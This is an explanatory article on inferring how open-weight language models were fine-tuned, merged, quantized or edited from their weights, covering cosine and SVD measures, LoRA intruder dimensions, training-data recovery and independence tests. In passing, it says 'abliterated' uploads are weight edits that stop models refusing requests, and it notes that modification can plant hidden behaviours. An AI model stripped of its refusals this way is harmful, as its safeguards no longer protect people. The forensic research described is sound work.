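# Detecting fine-tuning, merging and editing from the weights of released AI models

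## Released models and the ways they are modified

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download such a model, train it further, combine it with others or change selected weights directly, and publish the result as a new model. Anyone can also compare the weights of two published models, and researchers do this to try to work out whether one came from the other, how its maker modified it and, with more difficulty, how the change affects the model's behaviour.

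There is often little evidence to examine besides the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the recipe for its training data.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is the saved file, or set of files, that holds all the weights of a model at one moment. The weights are stored in named tables, most of them matrices. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has the same kinds of tables, with its own weights: several matrices for attention (the step that relates each word to the others), two or three for a small network that processes each word separately, and some short lists of scaling factors. A name such as "layers.12.self_attn.q_proj.weight" identifies a matrix's layer and its function within that layer. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns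 has almost 17 million entries.

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosts each model as a version-controlled folder of files, according to its *Hub documentation*. In the common "safetensors" format, each weight file opens with an index of its tables that gives their shapes, number formats and positions in the file. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for tracing a model's parentage that reads this index and then fetches only a sample of the weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the sample is 100 to 300 megabytes, while the whole checkpoint is about 15 gigabytes.

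That 15 gigabytes follows from the number format, since most models store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. The two widely used 16-bit formats are float16 and bfloat16, and bfloat16 has a larger range but less precision. Converting a model from float16 to bfloat16 therefore rounds most of its weights slightly, so two checkpoints can differ almost everywhere without any training and still be practically the same model.

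### How one model becomes another

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as *derived* only if it starts from another model's weights and is then further trained, quantized or merged. Borrowing the architecture or the code is not enough. OpenLLaMA, for instance, has matrices of the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently.

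The most familiar way to modify a released model is full fine-tuning, in which the maker continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset and every weight can change. Continued pretraining is the same operation with far more text, so the weights usually change more, but there is no sharp line between the two. Meta used continued pretraining to make its programming model CodeLlama from Llama 2.

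LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full count. The maker can publish the thin matrices alone, as an "adapter", or add their product into the base model and publish an ordinary checkpoint. In the second case, the layout of the checkpoint file doesn't show that LoRA was used.

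Other makers modify models without training them. Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. In a targeted edit, the maker calculates a small change to selected weight matrices, meant to alter one fact or behaviour, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Many uploads with "abliterated" in their names are such edits, intended to stop the model from refusing requests.

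Pruning and quantization make a model smaller. Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes whole units or layers, and deletion also changes the shapes of the matrices. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value on a coarse grid. With four bits, each block of neighbouring weights shares a grid of only sixteen values. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, takes up 4.4 gigabytes.

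In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation belongs on the list although it does not modify the teacher's weights. Because no weights are copied from the teacher to the student, comparing their weights cannot reveal that the student was trained this way.

A model can go through several of these operations in succession. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the documented descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 of them over five generations. The direct children were five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, and all the other descendants came from two of those fine-tunes. The weights of a model several generations down reflect every modification made along the way. Some developers also change the number of layers. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B expanded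 a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so layer 20 of the child no longer has an obvious counterpart in the parent.

### Measuring a change

Where the shapes do match, the natural first step is subtraction. The weight difference, written ΔW, is the weights of one model minus those of another, usually fine-tune minus base. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, use the merging literature's name for it, "task vector". A toy model with a single matrix of two rows and two columns is enough to show how the measurements work. Suppose two people fine-tune it separately:

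| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Fine-tune A | 2.24, 1.32 | −0.82, 3.24 |
| Fine-tune B | 2.24, 0.82 | −1.32, 3.24 |
| ΔW for A | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.24 |
| ΔW for B | 0.24, −0.18 | −0.32, 0.24 |

The norm measures size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A's weight difference, the squares add up to 0.25, so the norm is 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore changed the weights by about 13% of the base's norm, which is about 3.87.

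Cosine similarity measures direction and ignores size. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of numbers, divided by the product of their norms. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists with no direction in common and −1 for opposites. Between the base and fine-tune A it is 0.996. Fine-tunes A and B also look nearly identical by this measure, at 0.986, but only because they share a base. The cosine between their *weight differences* from the base is exactly 0, so the two sets of changes have no direction in common.

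Bin Adil and Aamir report that the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base typically have cosines of 0.99 or more with each other, while the changes that separate training runs make to those weights are nearly unrelated. In their tests, a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A claim that two models are "99% similar" is therefore nearly useless unless the reader knows whether it refers to the weights or to the changes.

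A norm or a cosine boils a matrix down to one number. Singular value decomposition keeps more. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value. (The raised T means that v is written as a row, so that u times v gives a full matrix.) The directions are the singular vectors, and the strongest piece comes first. A's weight difference has just one piece, with strength 0.5, input direction (0.6, 0.8) and output direction (0.8, 0.6). Feed it the input (0.6, 0.8) and the result is (0.4, 0.3), which is half the output direction. Feed it (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the input direction, and the result is zero. In other words, this fine-tune changed how the matrix treats one kind of input and left the other kind alone. B's weight difference also has a single piece, and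 it acts on exactly the input that A's ignores.

The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. A LoRA update 16 numbers wide has a rank of at most 16, in a matrix that could have 4,096 pieces. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank this way, though a few pieces may still dominate. If A's weight difference had a second piece of strength 0.1, the first would still account for 96% of the squared norm (0.25 out of 0.26).

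### Different numbers, same function

All of these measurements assume that each entry in one model's weights corresponds to the entry at the same position in the other's. This assumption can fail badly, even for two models that behave identically.

Swapping two hidden units in a network can greatly change its list of weights without changing any output. Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes 2x, the second computes −x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 3 times the first unit minus 4 times the second. For x = 1 the hidden units hold 2 and 0, and the output is 6; for x = −1 they hold 0 and 1, and the output is −4. If the two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network adds the same two contributions in the other order, so every output stays the same. But the list of weights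 changes from (2, −1, 3, −4) to (−1, 2, −4, 3). The cosine similarity between the two lists is −0.93, close to the −1 that would mean they point in opposite directions.

A weight symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function unchanged. The simplest kind is reordering hidden units, and a layer with thousands of units can be reordered in an enormous number of ways. Another kind is rescaling, such as doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight in the small network above, which does not change the output.

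Symmetry is why arithmetic on weights makes sense only between certain models. Averaging the original network with its swapped copy makes both incoming weights 0.5 and both outgoing weights −0.5. For x = 1, the averaged network outputs −0.5, although both of the networks that went into it output 6. Hitit and colleagues note that anyone merging models from different bases must therefore match up the models' units first.

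The problem mostly disappears within a family. Fine-tuning moves the weights so little that a child keeps its parent's ordering, as Horwitz and colleagues point out, and so do the child's own children. Independent models, which start from different random weights, would share an order only by chance. A high plain cosine similarity is therefore very hard to explain without a common ancestor, which makes the measure effective on honest uploads. A low value is weaker evidence that two models are unrelated, because somebody may have reordered the units, perhaps unintentionally. For example, the standard program for converting Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular format for quantized copies, reorders the rows of certain attention matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir had to undo this before their tool could compare such copies with their parents.

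### Why parentage has to be inferred

Hugging Face's *Models* page lists 3,192,960 models. An uploader can name the parent model in a metadata field and mark the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. The field is optional, and nobody checks its contents.

Fewer than 30% of models name a parent, by Horwitz and colleagues' count. A more widely repeated figure, that "over 60%" lack documentation, has been reported inconsistently. It probably comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier study by the same group of about 800,000 models. About 36% of those models had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Adding the models whose cards had no useful information about a parent brought the total to about 60%. Horwitz and colleagues later wrote that over 60% of models had no documentation at all, and Bin Adil and Aamir,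 citing them, wrote that over 60% document no parentage.

The claim about missing documentation looks too strong. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models in 2025 and found cards for 67% of them, about the same share as in the 2024 study. The claim about parentage is, if anything, too mild. Many of the cards that mentioned an ancestor named only the root of the family, not the immediate parent. Based on a manual reading of 500 cards, the 2024 study estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, or about one model in five overall. These counts all predate the latest million or so uploads. A blank field is not always an omission, since a model trained from scratch has no parent.

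The existing documentation gets thinner with each generation of models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Licences are no better a guide to a model's parentage, because they changed in about 15% of some 320,000 documented parent–child pairs, often from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. When Google's Gemma licence was replaced, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which shares Gemma's requirement to pass its terms on to later recipients.

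The original developers don't offer much help either. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found no mention of provenance techniques in the technical reports and model cards of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, though they caution that developers may use methods they do not report.

Even for the best-known family, the number of derivatives is uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its Qwen models had more than 300,000. In December the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Hugging Face最新报告*, cited a figure of more than 170,000 from Hugging Face's own report. The two counts may well cover different things, but no reliable register exists to check either against.

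How a model was made matters commercially and politically as well as technically. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a news report on Hugging Face's summer survey. There have been public disputes over undeclared parent models, including one in 2025 about whether Huawei had built a model on Qwen. Stricter upload rules might help with future models, but Horwitz and colleagues doubt that developers would comply, and the rules wouldn't help with the millions of models already online.

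### Three separate questions

Casper and colleagues describe provenance and forensics with two questions: "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" Somebody about to use the model will also want to know how it now behaves. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these three questions for evidence about another.

A tool can identify a model's parent correctly and still mislabel how the model was modified. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool did this with Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a community fine-tune of Llama 2, which it labelled a quantized copy. The fine-tuning had moved the weights so little that the cosine with the parent was 0.9998, and the two checkpoints used different 16-bit formats, so the tool attributed the whole difference to rounding. The tool can also make the opposite mistake, because coarse rounding and light training shift the cosine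 by similar amounts. It classes a heavily quantized copy of a base model as a fine-tune, with a warning that the label may be wrong. In both cases the tool finds the right family, but that doesn't show whether the model will refuse a dangerous request or has picked up a hidden behaviour while being modified.

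## What training leaves in the weight difference

An investigator who knows the base model can subtract its weights from the child's and examine how large the change is, which weights it affects and what shape it has. All three give clues about how the maker trained the model, although some are weaker than they first appear.

### How far a fine-tune moves

Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, measured these changes in Laya, a small model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the released checkpoint many times. Some runs differed in their training recipe, and others only in the random seed, which fixes chance details such as the order of the examples. The released weights have a norm of 1427.2, and the plain fine-tune moved them by 6.34, or 0.44%. A typical weight of about 0.07 shifted by about 0.0003. If the change is at right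 angles to the base, the cosine between the two checkpoints is 0.99999. This small change raised accuracy on the main test from 72.9% to 92.6%.

Training changed far more of the values in some parts of the model than in others. In the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each word or word fragment, 81% of the values were bit-for-bit identical to the released ones after training. The share was 6% to 7% in the layers that Khan and colleagues list, and only 2% in the output head, which turns the model's internal result into a decision. Across the whole model, 16% of the values were unchanged.

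The training data and the learning rate (step size) probably explain most of this pattern. An embedding row receives a gradient, the signal for which way to move a weight, only when its word occurs in the training text. The 2,818 examples leave much of the vocabulary unused, so the rows for those words stayed untouched. The head changed heavily partly because its learning rate was four times that of the main network.

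Khan and colleagues also trained variants of Laya with an extra skill and compared their weights with those of the plain fine-tune. The head and two small parts next to it make up 6.3% of the weights but held about half of the squared difference. Copying only these parts, which had changed the most, into the plain fine-tune transferred none of the four skills tested.

### The angle between two fine-tunes

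The distances between checkpoints are enough to work out whether two fine-tunes moved in similar directions. The base and the two fine-tunes form a triangle, so the law of cosines applies:

cosine = (a² + b² − d²) / 2ab

Here a and b are the distances the two fine-tunes moved from the base, and d is the distance between them. Laya's plain fine-tune moved 6.34, and a second run with a different seed ended up 6.67 away from it. If the second run also moved 6.34, the cosine is (40.2 + 40.2 − 44.5) / 80.4, or about 0.45. This assumption matters little, since a move of 6.0 would give 0.42 and a move of 6.7 would give 0.48. Khan and colleagues calculated the cosine directly from the weights and found an average of 0.42 between runs of the same recipe.

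That is far above the near-zero values typical of separate training runs, because all these models shared most of their training examples, and any fine-tune on those examples moves the weights in much the same way. The value does not establish a shared recipe, since runs with different recipes scored 0.41.

The size of the weight difference was no better at identifying the recipe. The variants differed from the plain fine-tune by 0.46% to 0.52% of the released model's norm, while two plain runs with different seeds differed from each other by 0.47%. To isolate the recipe's contribution, Khan and colleagues trained two of the variants with several seeds, subtracted the plain model with the matching seed from each, and compared the results. The cosine between seeds was 0.04 for one recipe and 0.02 for the other. A control that paired different recipes also gave 0.02. They estimate that only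 about 3% of a variant's squared difference from the plain model comes from the recipe and the rest from seed noise. The recipe's share may be even smaller, because the control's cosine was about as high as those for matching recipes.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applies the same standard to activations, the values a model computes while it runs. It counts a difference between base and fine-tune only if that difference exceeds the variation between seeds. This standard is hard to meet for a downloaded model because its maker has usually published only one run. The investigator would have to repeat the training, which requires the training data.

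### Weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged

In 2025, researchers noticed that the share of unchanged weights seemed to distinguish two common kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers supplied in advance. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning only 6% to 15%. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its base model's weights unchanged.

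Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A fixed tolerance is unreliable in bfloat16, because the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. A weight of 0.001 can move to the next available value, 0.0000076 away, and still count as unchanged. With a test equivalent to bit-for-bit equality, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found generally lower shares for reinforcement learning, but the two kinds of training remained clearly apart. Some of their comparisons:

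| Parent | Child | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | Reinforcement learning, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% |
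| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% |

An investigator could easily miss the pattern in the two Klear models. The effect of reinforcement learning is visible because the developers published the checkpoint from just before it. Someone with only the original Qwen base and the final model would see the combined change from both training stages, and the supervised stage had already altered more than 99% of the weights.

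The unchanged weights seem to result mainly from small training steps combined with coarse rounding. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. But a change shows up in bfloat16 only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003, a change that large takes about 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps add up, but a bfloat16 checkpoint contains only the rounded values.

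If this explanation is right, larger steps should make the effect disappear, and it largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. More training also weakens it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked a model through reinforcement learning and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell. A high share is therefore evidence of small or few steps, which can have causes other than reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern after supervised training on filtered answers that the model itself had generated. They attribute the pattern mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

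Zhu and colleagues think that rounding exposes an underlying pattern. In their account, reinforcement learning steers changes away from the base's strongest singular directions, so it preserves the overall structure of each matrix better than supervised fine-tuning does. They examined five models trained from the same base with different data and algorithms. In one attention matrix, of the weights changed in either model of a pair, 58% were changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the changes in two such models are almost at right angles at every layer. These findings are compatible if separate runs tend to alter the same weights but push them in unrelated directions. In that case, the list of altered weights mostly reflects the base model, and a large overlap would not be good evidence of shared training data.

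How far the weights moved is another clue to how a model was trained. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), supervised fine-tuning moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did. The supervised changes were also more redundant, in that randomly discarding part of them harmed the model less than it did after reinforcement learning.

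### Rank, LoRA and new directions

LoRA should be the easiest method to recognise because it limits the rank of the weight difference. But adding the update to a 16-bit checkpoint also rounds the result, and the rounding errors add thousands of small nonzero singular values to the difference. For a rank-16 LoRA, the investigator then has to look for a sharp drop after the sixteenth singular value, and that drop can blur if the fine-tuning was very light. Makers also often apply LoRA to only some of the matrices, leaving the others bit-identical to the original.

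Reports about the rank of reinforcement-learning changes seem to contradict each other, but they may be compatible, because rank counts every piece, however weak. Mukherjee and colleagues found an average rank between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum, while *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* cites 2026 work by Wei and colleagues in which such changes are "close to rank one". Suppose a difference has one piece of strength 1 and 4,095 pieces of strength 0.001. Its rank is 4,096, the maximum, yet the first piece accounts for 99.6% of the squared norm, so the difference could be described as either full rank or close to rank one. A claim about rank therefore needs to include how quickly the strengths fall off.

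LoRA can also leave a trace in the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) call this trace an *intruder dimension*, which they define as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine with every singular vector of the original is below a chosen threshold. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can easily have a low cosine with every original singular vector, even though the originals span the whole space. For example, a direction spread evenly over 4,096 original vectors has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them.

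Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders by comparing the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the original ones. In LLaMA2-7B, they found intruders in LoRA models with ranks up to at least 256, but almost none in fully fine-tuned models, even at lenient thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. The results differ because LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions, and one of these can become strong enough to rank among the matrix's leading directions. Full fine-tuning makes smaller adjustments to the existing directions. A LoRA of rank 2,048, which is hardly low-rank, left no intruders after training on mathematics.

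A missing intruder doesn't rule out LoRA, though. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derived a critical strength for each layer, above which an update should produce an intruder. This threshold depends on the singular values of the original matrix and the strength of the update's largest piece. They tested it on 18 LoRA adapters and found the actual threshold within a factor of two of the prediction in 82% of layers. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer, but a weak LoRA update can stay below it too.

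Continued pretraining has no comparable signature. Bin Adil and Aamir label heavier continuations separately, but their tool distinguishes them from ordinary fine-tunes mainly by how far the cosine has fallen. The embedding table could help in some cases. Long training on varied text should use nearly the whole vocabulary, so a narrow dataset would better explain a table that is 81% unchanged, unless the updates were too small to survive rounding.

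### A light fine-tune or a quantized copy?

The cosine alone often can't separate a light fine-tune from a quantized copy, but converting it to a distance helps. For a small change at right angles to the base, the size of the change is about √(2(1 − cosine)) times the base's norm. The four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, with a cosine of 0.998, is about 6.3% away from its parent, while Laya's fine-tune moved only 0.44%. Rounding a model to four bits can therefore change its weights about fourteen times as much as fine-tuning it on a task.

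Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified the Nous-Hermes model as a quantized copy. By the same conversion, the model's cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to a change of about 2%. Rounding to bfloat16 moves each weight by at most half the gap between neighbouring values, which changes the weights by roughly 0.15% of their norm. The difference in number format is therefore more than ten times too small to explain the change.

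A better test is to repeat the rounding. If the child is only a converted copy, rounding the suspected parent to the child's format should reproduce the child bit for bit, whereas fine-tuning leaves mismatches. The test also works for coarser quantization if the investigator knows the program and settings the maker used. If not, the investigator can count the distinct values in each block of weights. A simple four-bit copy has at most sixteen per block, even if it is later saved as an ordinary 16-bit file, and further training would usually spread the weights over more values.

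The hardest case is a model that was lightly fine-tuned and then quantized. Most of its weights will round to the same values as the parent's, and only those near the boundary between two grid values will round differently. An investigator who can reproduce the quantization exactly may still find these weights. Otherwise, the rounding error may hide the fine-tune.

### Looking for the training data

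The direction of a weight difference also contains information about the training data. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and the final change is roughly the sum of those pushes. A researcher with candidate texts can therefore look for those that would have pushed the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, turned this idea into a search method called SELECT. It works as follows:

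1. Take a large public collection of texts. For a classification task, use the fine-tuned model to label each text.
2. Create artificial checkpoints on the straight line between the base and the fine-tune, since the real intermediate ones are usually unavailable.
3. At each of these points, compute the gradient that each text produces in the model's last layer, and compress it into a few thousand numbers.
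4. Choose texts one at a time, each time adding the one that best aligns the *combined* push with the direction to the fine-tune.

The last step matters because the texts with the best individual scores tend to be near-duplicates. In news classification, a model trained on the 1,000 texts with the best individual scores reached 48% accuracy, while one trained on 1,000 random texts reached 66%. SELECT reached 80%, compared with 88% for the real training data. SELECT fell further short of the real data on two other tasks, with 60% against 88% for classifying encyclopedia entries and 64% against 81% for film reviews.

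Morris and colleagues also tried SELECT on language models fine-tuned on web text, and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). For a Llama model with three billion weights, the texts SELECT chose gave 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the real data. With one billion weights, using the direction of the weight difference added almost nothing, since SELECT gave 2.61 and the much simpler method of choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63.

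SELECT finds useful substitutes for the training data, a weaker result than recovering the data itself. In the web-text experiments, its choices were barely closer to the real dataset than random ones, at 1.329 versus 1.331 on a standard measure of distance. The outcome depends heavily on the collection searched. For the news classifier, Wikipedia passages gave 79% accuracy, but film reviews gave 36%. When Morris and colleagues mixed some of the real training examples into the collection, the selection got closer to the original dataset as their share grew. SELECT could therefore help locate a dataset that is already public, but it can't reconstruct one that isn't in the collection.

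The method assumes that the investigator has the right base model and knows the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and the number of training steps. Knowing the optimizer seems less important. When Morris and colleagues varied the optimizer in the original training and the retraining, SELECT's perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, while random selection never did better than 3.39. The reported scores also come from the best of up to 100 passes through the selected texts, and the best pass was chosen using validation data that an outsider might not have.

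*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has the more modest goal of estimating what share of the training data came from each of several known categories. It also starts by interpolating between base and fine-tune, at fifteen evenly spaced points. At each point, it measures how strongly each of 2,500 sample texts would push the model towards the fine-tune, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and averages them by category. With four categories, the result is a table of four rows and fifteen columns. The simple version averages each row and converts the averages into shares. The more elaborate version trains a small neural network on fine-tunes whose data shares are known to predict the shares from the full table.

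Huang and colleagues tested WARP on two small, older language models, BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples from each of four datasets. The categories were the datasets' own labels, such as news topics or review ratings. These are the average gaps between the estimated and true share of a category:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
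| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The figures for WARP are from its best interpolation method in each case. Membership inference means guessing which individual texts a model was trained on, here from how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions on them. It beat the simple version of WARP on BERT, although Huang and colleagues write that the simple version outperforms all baselines. The trained version's error was about a quarter lower than that of membership inference on both models. In the workshop abstract, Huang and colleagues gave slightly higher errors for the trained version, 0.048 and 0.117.

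An error of 0.046 is small enough to distinguish a dataset that is half sports news from one that is a quarter sports news. An error of 0.104 means the estimated shares are off by about ten percentage points on average, which can easily put the categories in the wrong order. The simple version also did poorly when Huang and colleagues varied how long they trained GPT-2 on news topics. Its error was 0.175 after 9 passes through the data and 0.193 after 18, while guessing equal shares gave 0.179. The trained version's error stayed between 0.124 and 0.147.

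Surprisingly, the artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during training, whose best average errors were 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a real training path is noisier than a straight line. The result helps outsiders, who rarely have the real checkpoints.

WARP's other requirements are harder to meet. The investigator must already know the list of categories and have labelled samples from the same source as the training data. For the trained version of WARP, they must also fine-tune the base model dozens of times on known mixtures. This takes little compute for BERT but a lot for a current language model, whose developer may have combined continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line between the first and last checkpoints is still a useful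 approximation of the path the weights take through such training.

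## Testing whether two models share an initialization

Subtracting one model's weights from another's is useful only if the two models are related, which is often the point in dispute. A cosine similarity of 0.999 leaves hardly any doubt that they are. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it could remain from a shared origin after long training or be typical of unrelated models with that design. A statistical test calculates how often unrelated models would match at least this closely by chance.

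### What counts as independent

Before training, the developer's software fills a model's matrices with random values, called the initialization, which training gradually turns into the finished weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats only the initialization as random. It treats everything else, including the data, the order of the examples and any randomness during training, as part of a fixed procedure that converts starting weights into final ones. The paper tests the hypothesis that two models' final weights are statistically independent, which holds whenever the developers drew the starting weights separately.

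By this definition, two models trained on the same data are independent if each started from its own random weights. A student model that starts from fresh random weights is independent of its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training a small Qwen model on the outputs of its R1 model, is therefore related to Qwen and independent of R1.

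Two models are not independent if one is a fine-tune of the other, if both are fine-tunes of the same base, or if they share even a few layers. The test does not distinguish between these cases, so an investigator needs other evidence to decide which model is the parent. Under this definition, models can also count as related without any copying, because two teams that use the same program, hardware and random seed will start from identical weights.

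### Simulating a model by shuffling it

Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change what the model computes, and the test relies on this weight symmetry. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues apply the test to the small network within each layer, which processes every word separately.

At the start, the software draws the weights of all hidden units in this network from the same distribution, so no position is special. Training then adjusts each unit according to its weights and gradients, without regard to whether it is unit 5 or unit 5,000. Shuffling the units and then training therefore gives the same result as training first and shuffling afterwards. If A stands for the training procedure, θ⁰ for the starting weights and π for a reordering, then

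π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰)).

Reordering the hidden units of a finished model takes seconds and gives the same model as training from a different starting point that was just as likely to come up as the real one. An investigator can therefore create as many equally likely versions of the model as needed without repeating any training.

Suppose the investigator measures the similarity between model 1 and model 2, then repeats the measurement with 99 copies of model 1 whose units have been shuffled. If the two models are independent, model 2 is unrelated to the order of units in model 1, so the original is equally likely to take any place in the similarity ranking of 100. If the original is the most similar to model 2, the p-value is 0.01, because independent models would produce that result once in a hundred comparisons. This holds for any measure of similarity, although a poor measure will miss related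 pairs.

The drawback is that a p-value of one in a million would require about a million shuffled copies, each compared with model 2 across billions of weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues avoid this by measuring the order of the units directly.

### A calculation with four hidden units

The three toy models here are a parent, a child fine-tuned from it, and a third model unrelated to both. Each model has four hidden units, and each unit has two incoming weights.

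| Hidden unit | Parent | Child | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.96, 0.28 | −0.28, −0.96 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.28, 0.96 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 3 | −1, 0 | −0.96, 0.28 | −0.6, 0.8 |
| 4 | 0, −1 | 0.28, −0.96 | −0.96, 0.28 |

The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the cosine between every row of the parent and every row of the other model. The parent's unit 1, for instance, scores 0.96, 0.28, −0.96 and 0.28 against the child's four units.
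2. Pair up the units one to one so that the total of the cosines is as high as possible. In the child, each unit pairs with the one in the same position, so the partners' positions are 1, 2, 3, 4. In the unrelated model they are 2, 3, 4, 1.
3. Measure how well this list agrees with the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / h(h² − 1). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. For the child, every d is zero and r is 1. For the unrelated model, the squared differences are 1, 1, 1 and 9, so r = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.
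4. Work out how often chance would do at least as well. Four units have 24 possible orders, all equally likely if the models are independent. Only one of them gives r = 1, so the p-value for the child is 1/24, or about 0.042. Fifteen of them give −0.2 or more, so the p-value for the unrelated model is 15/24, or 0.625.

The unrelated model's pairs have cosines between 0.8 and 0.96, nearly as high as the child's, because with only two weights per unit, some unit always points in roughly the right direction. The test still works because it uses the cosines only to find partners and then checks their positions.

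A test on four units can never give a p-value below 0.042. A layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, which can be ordered in so many ways that a perfect match by luck is practically impossible. Because there are too many orders to count, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues convert r into a p-value with a standard formula based on Student's t-distribution. They describe their p-values as exact, but strictly speaking only counting the orders gives an exact p-value. The formula is an approximation that works well for thousands of units but fails for four, where it would give a p-value of zero when r = 1.

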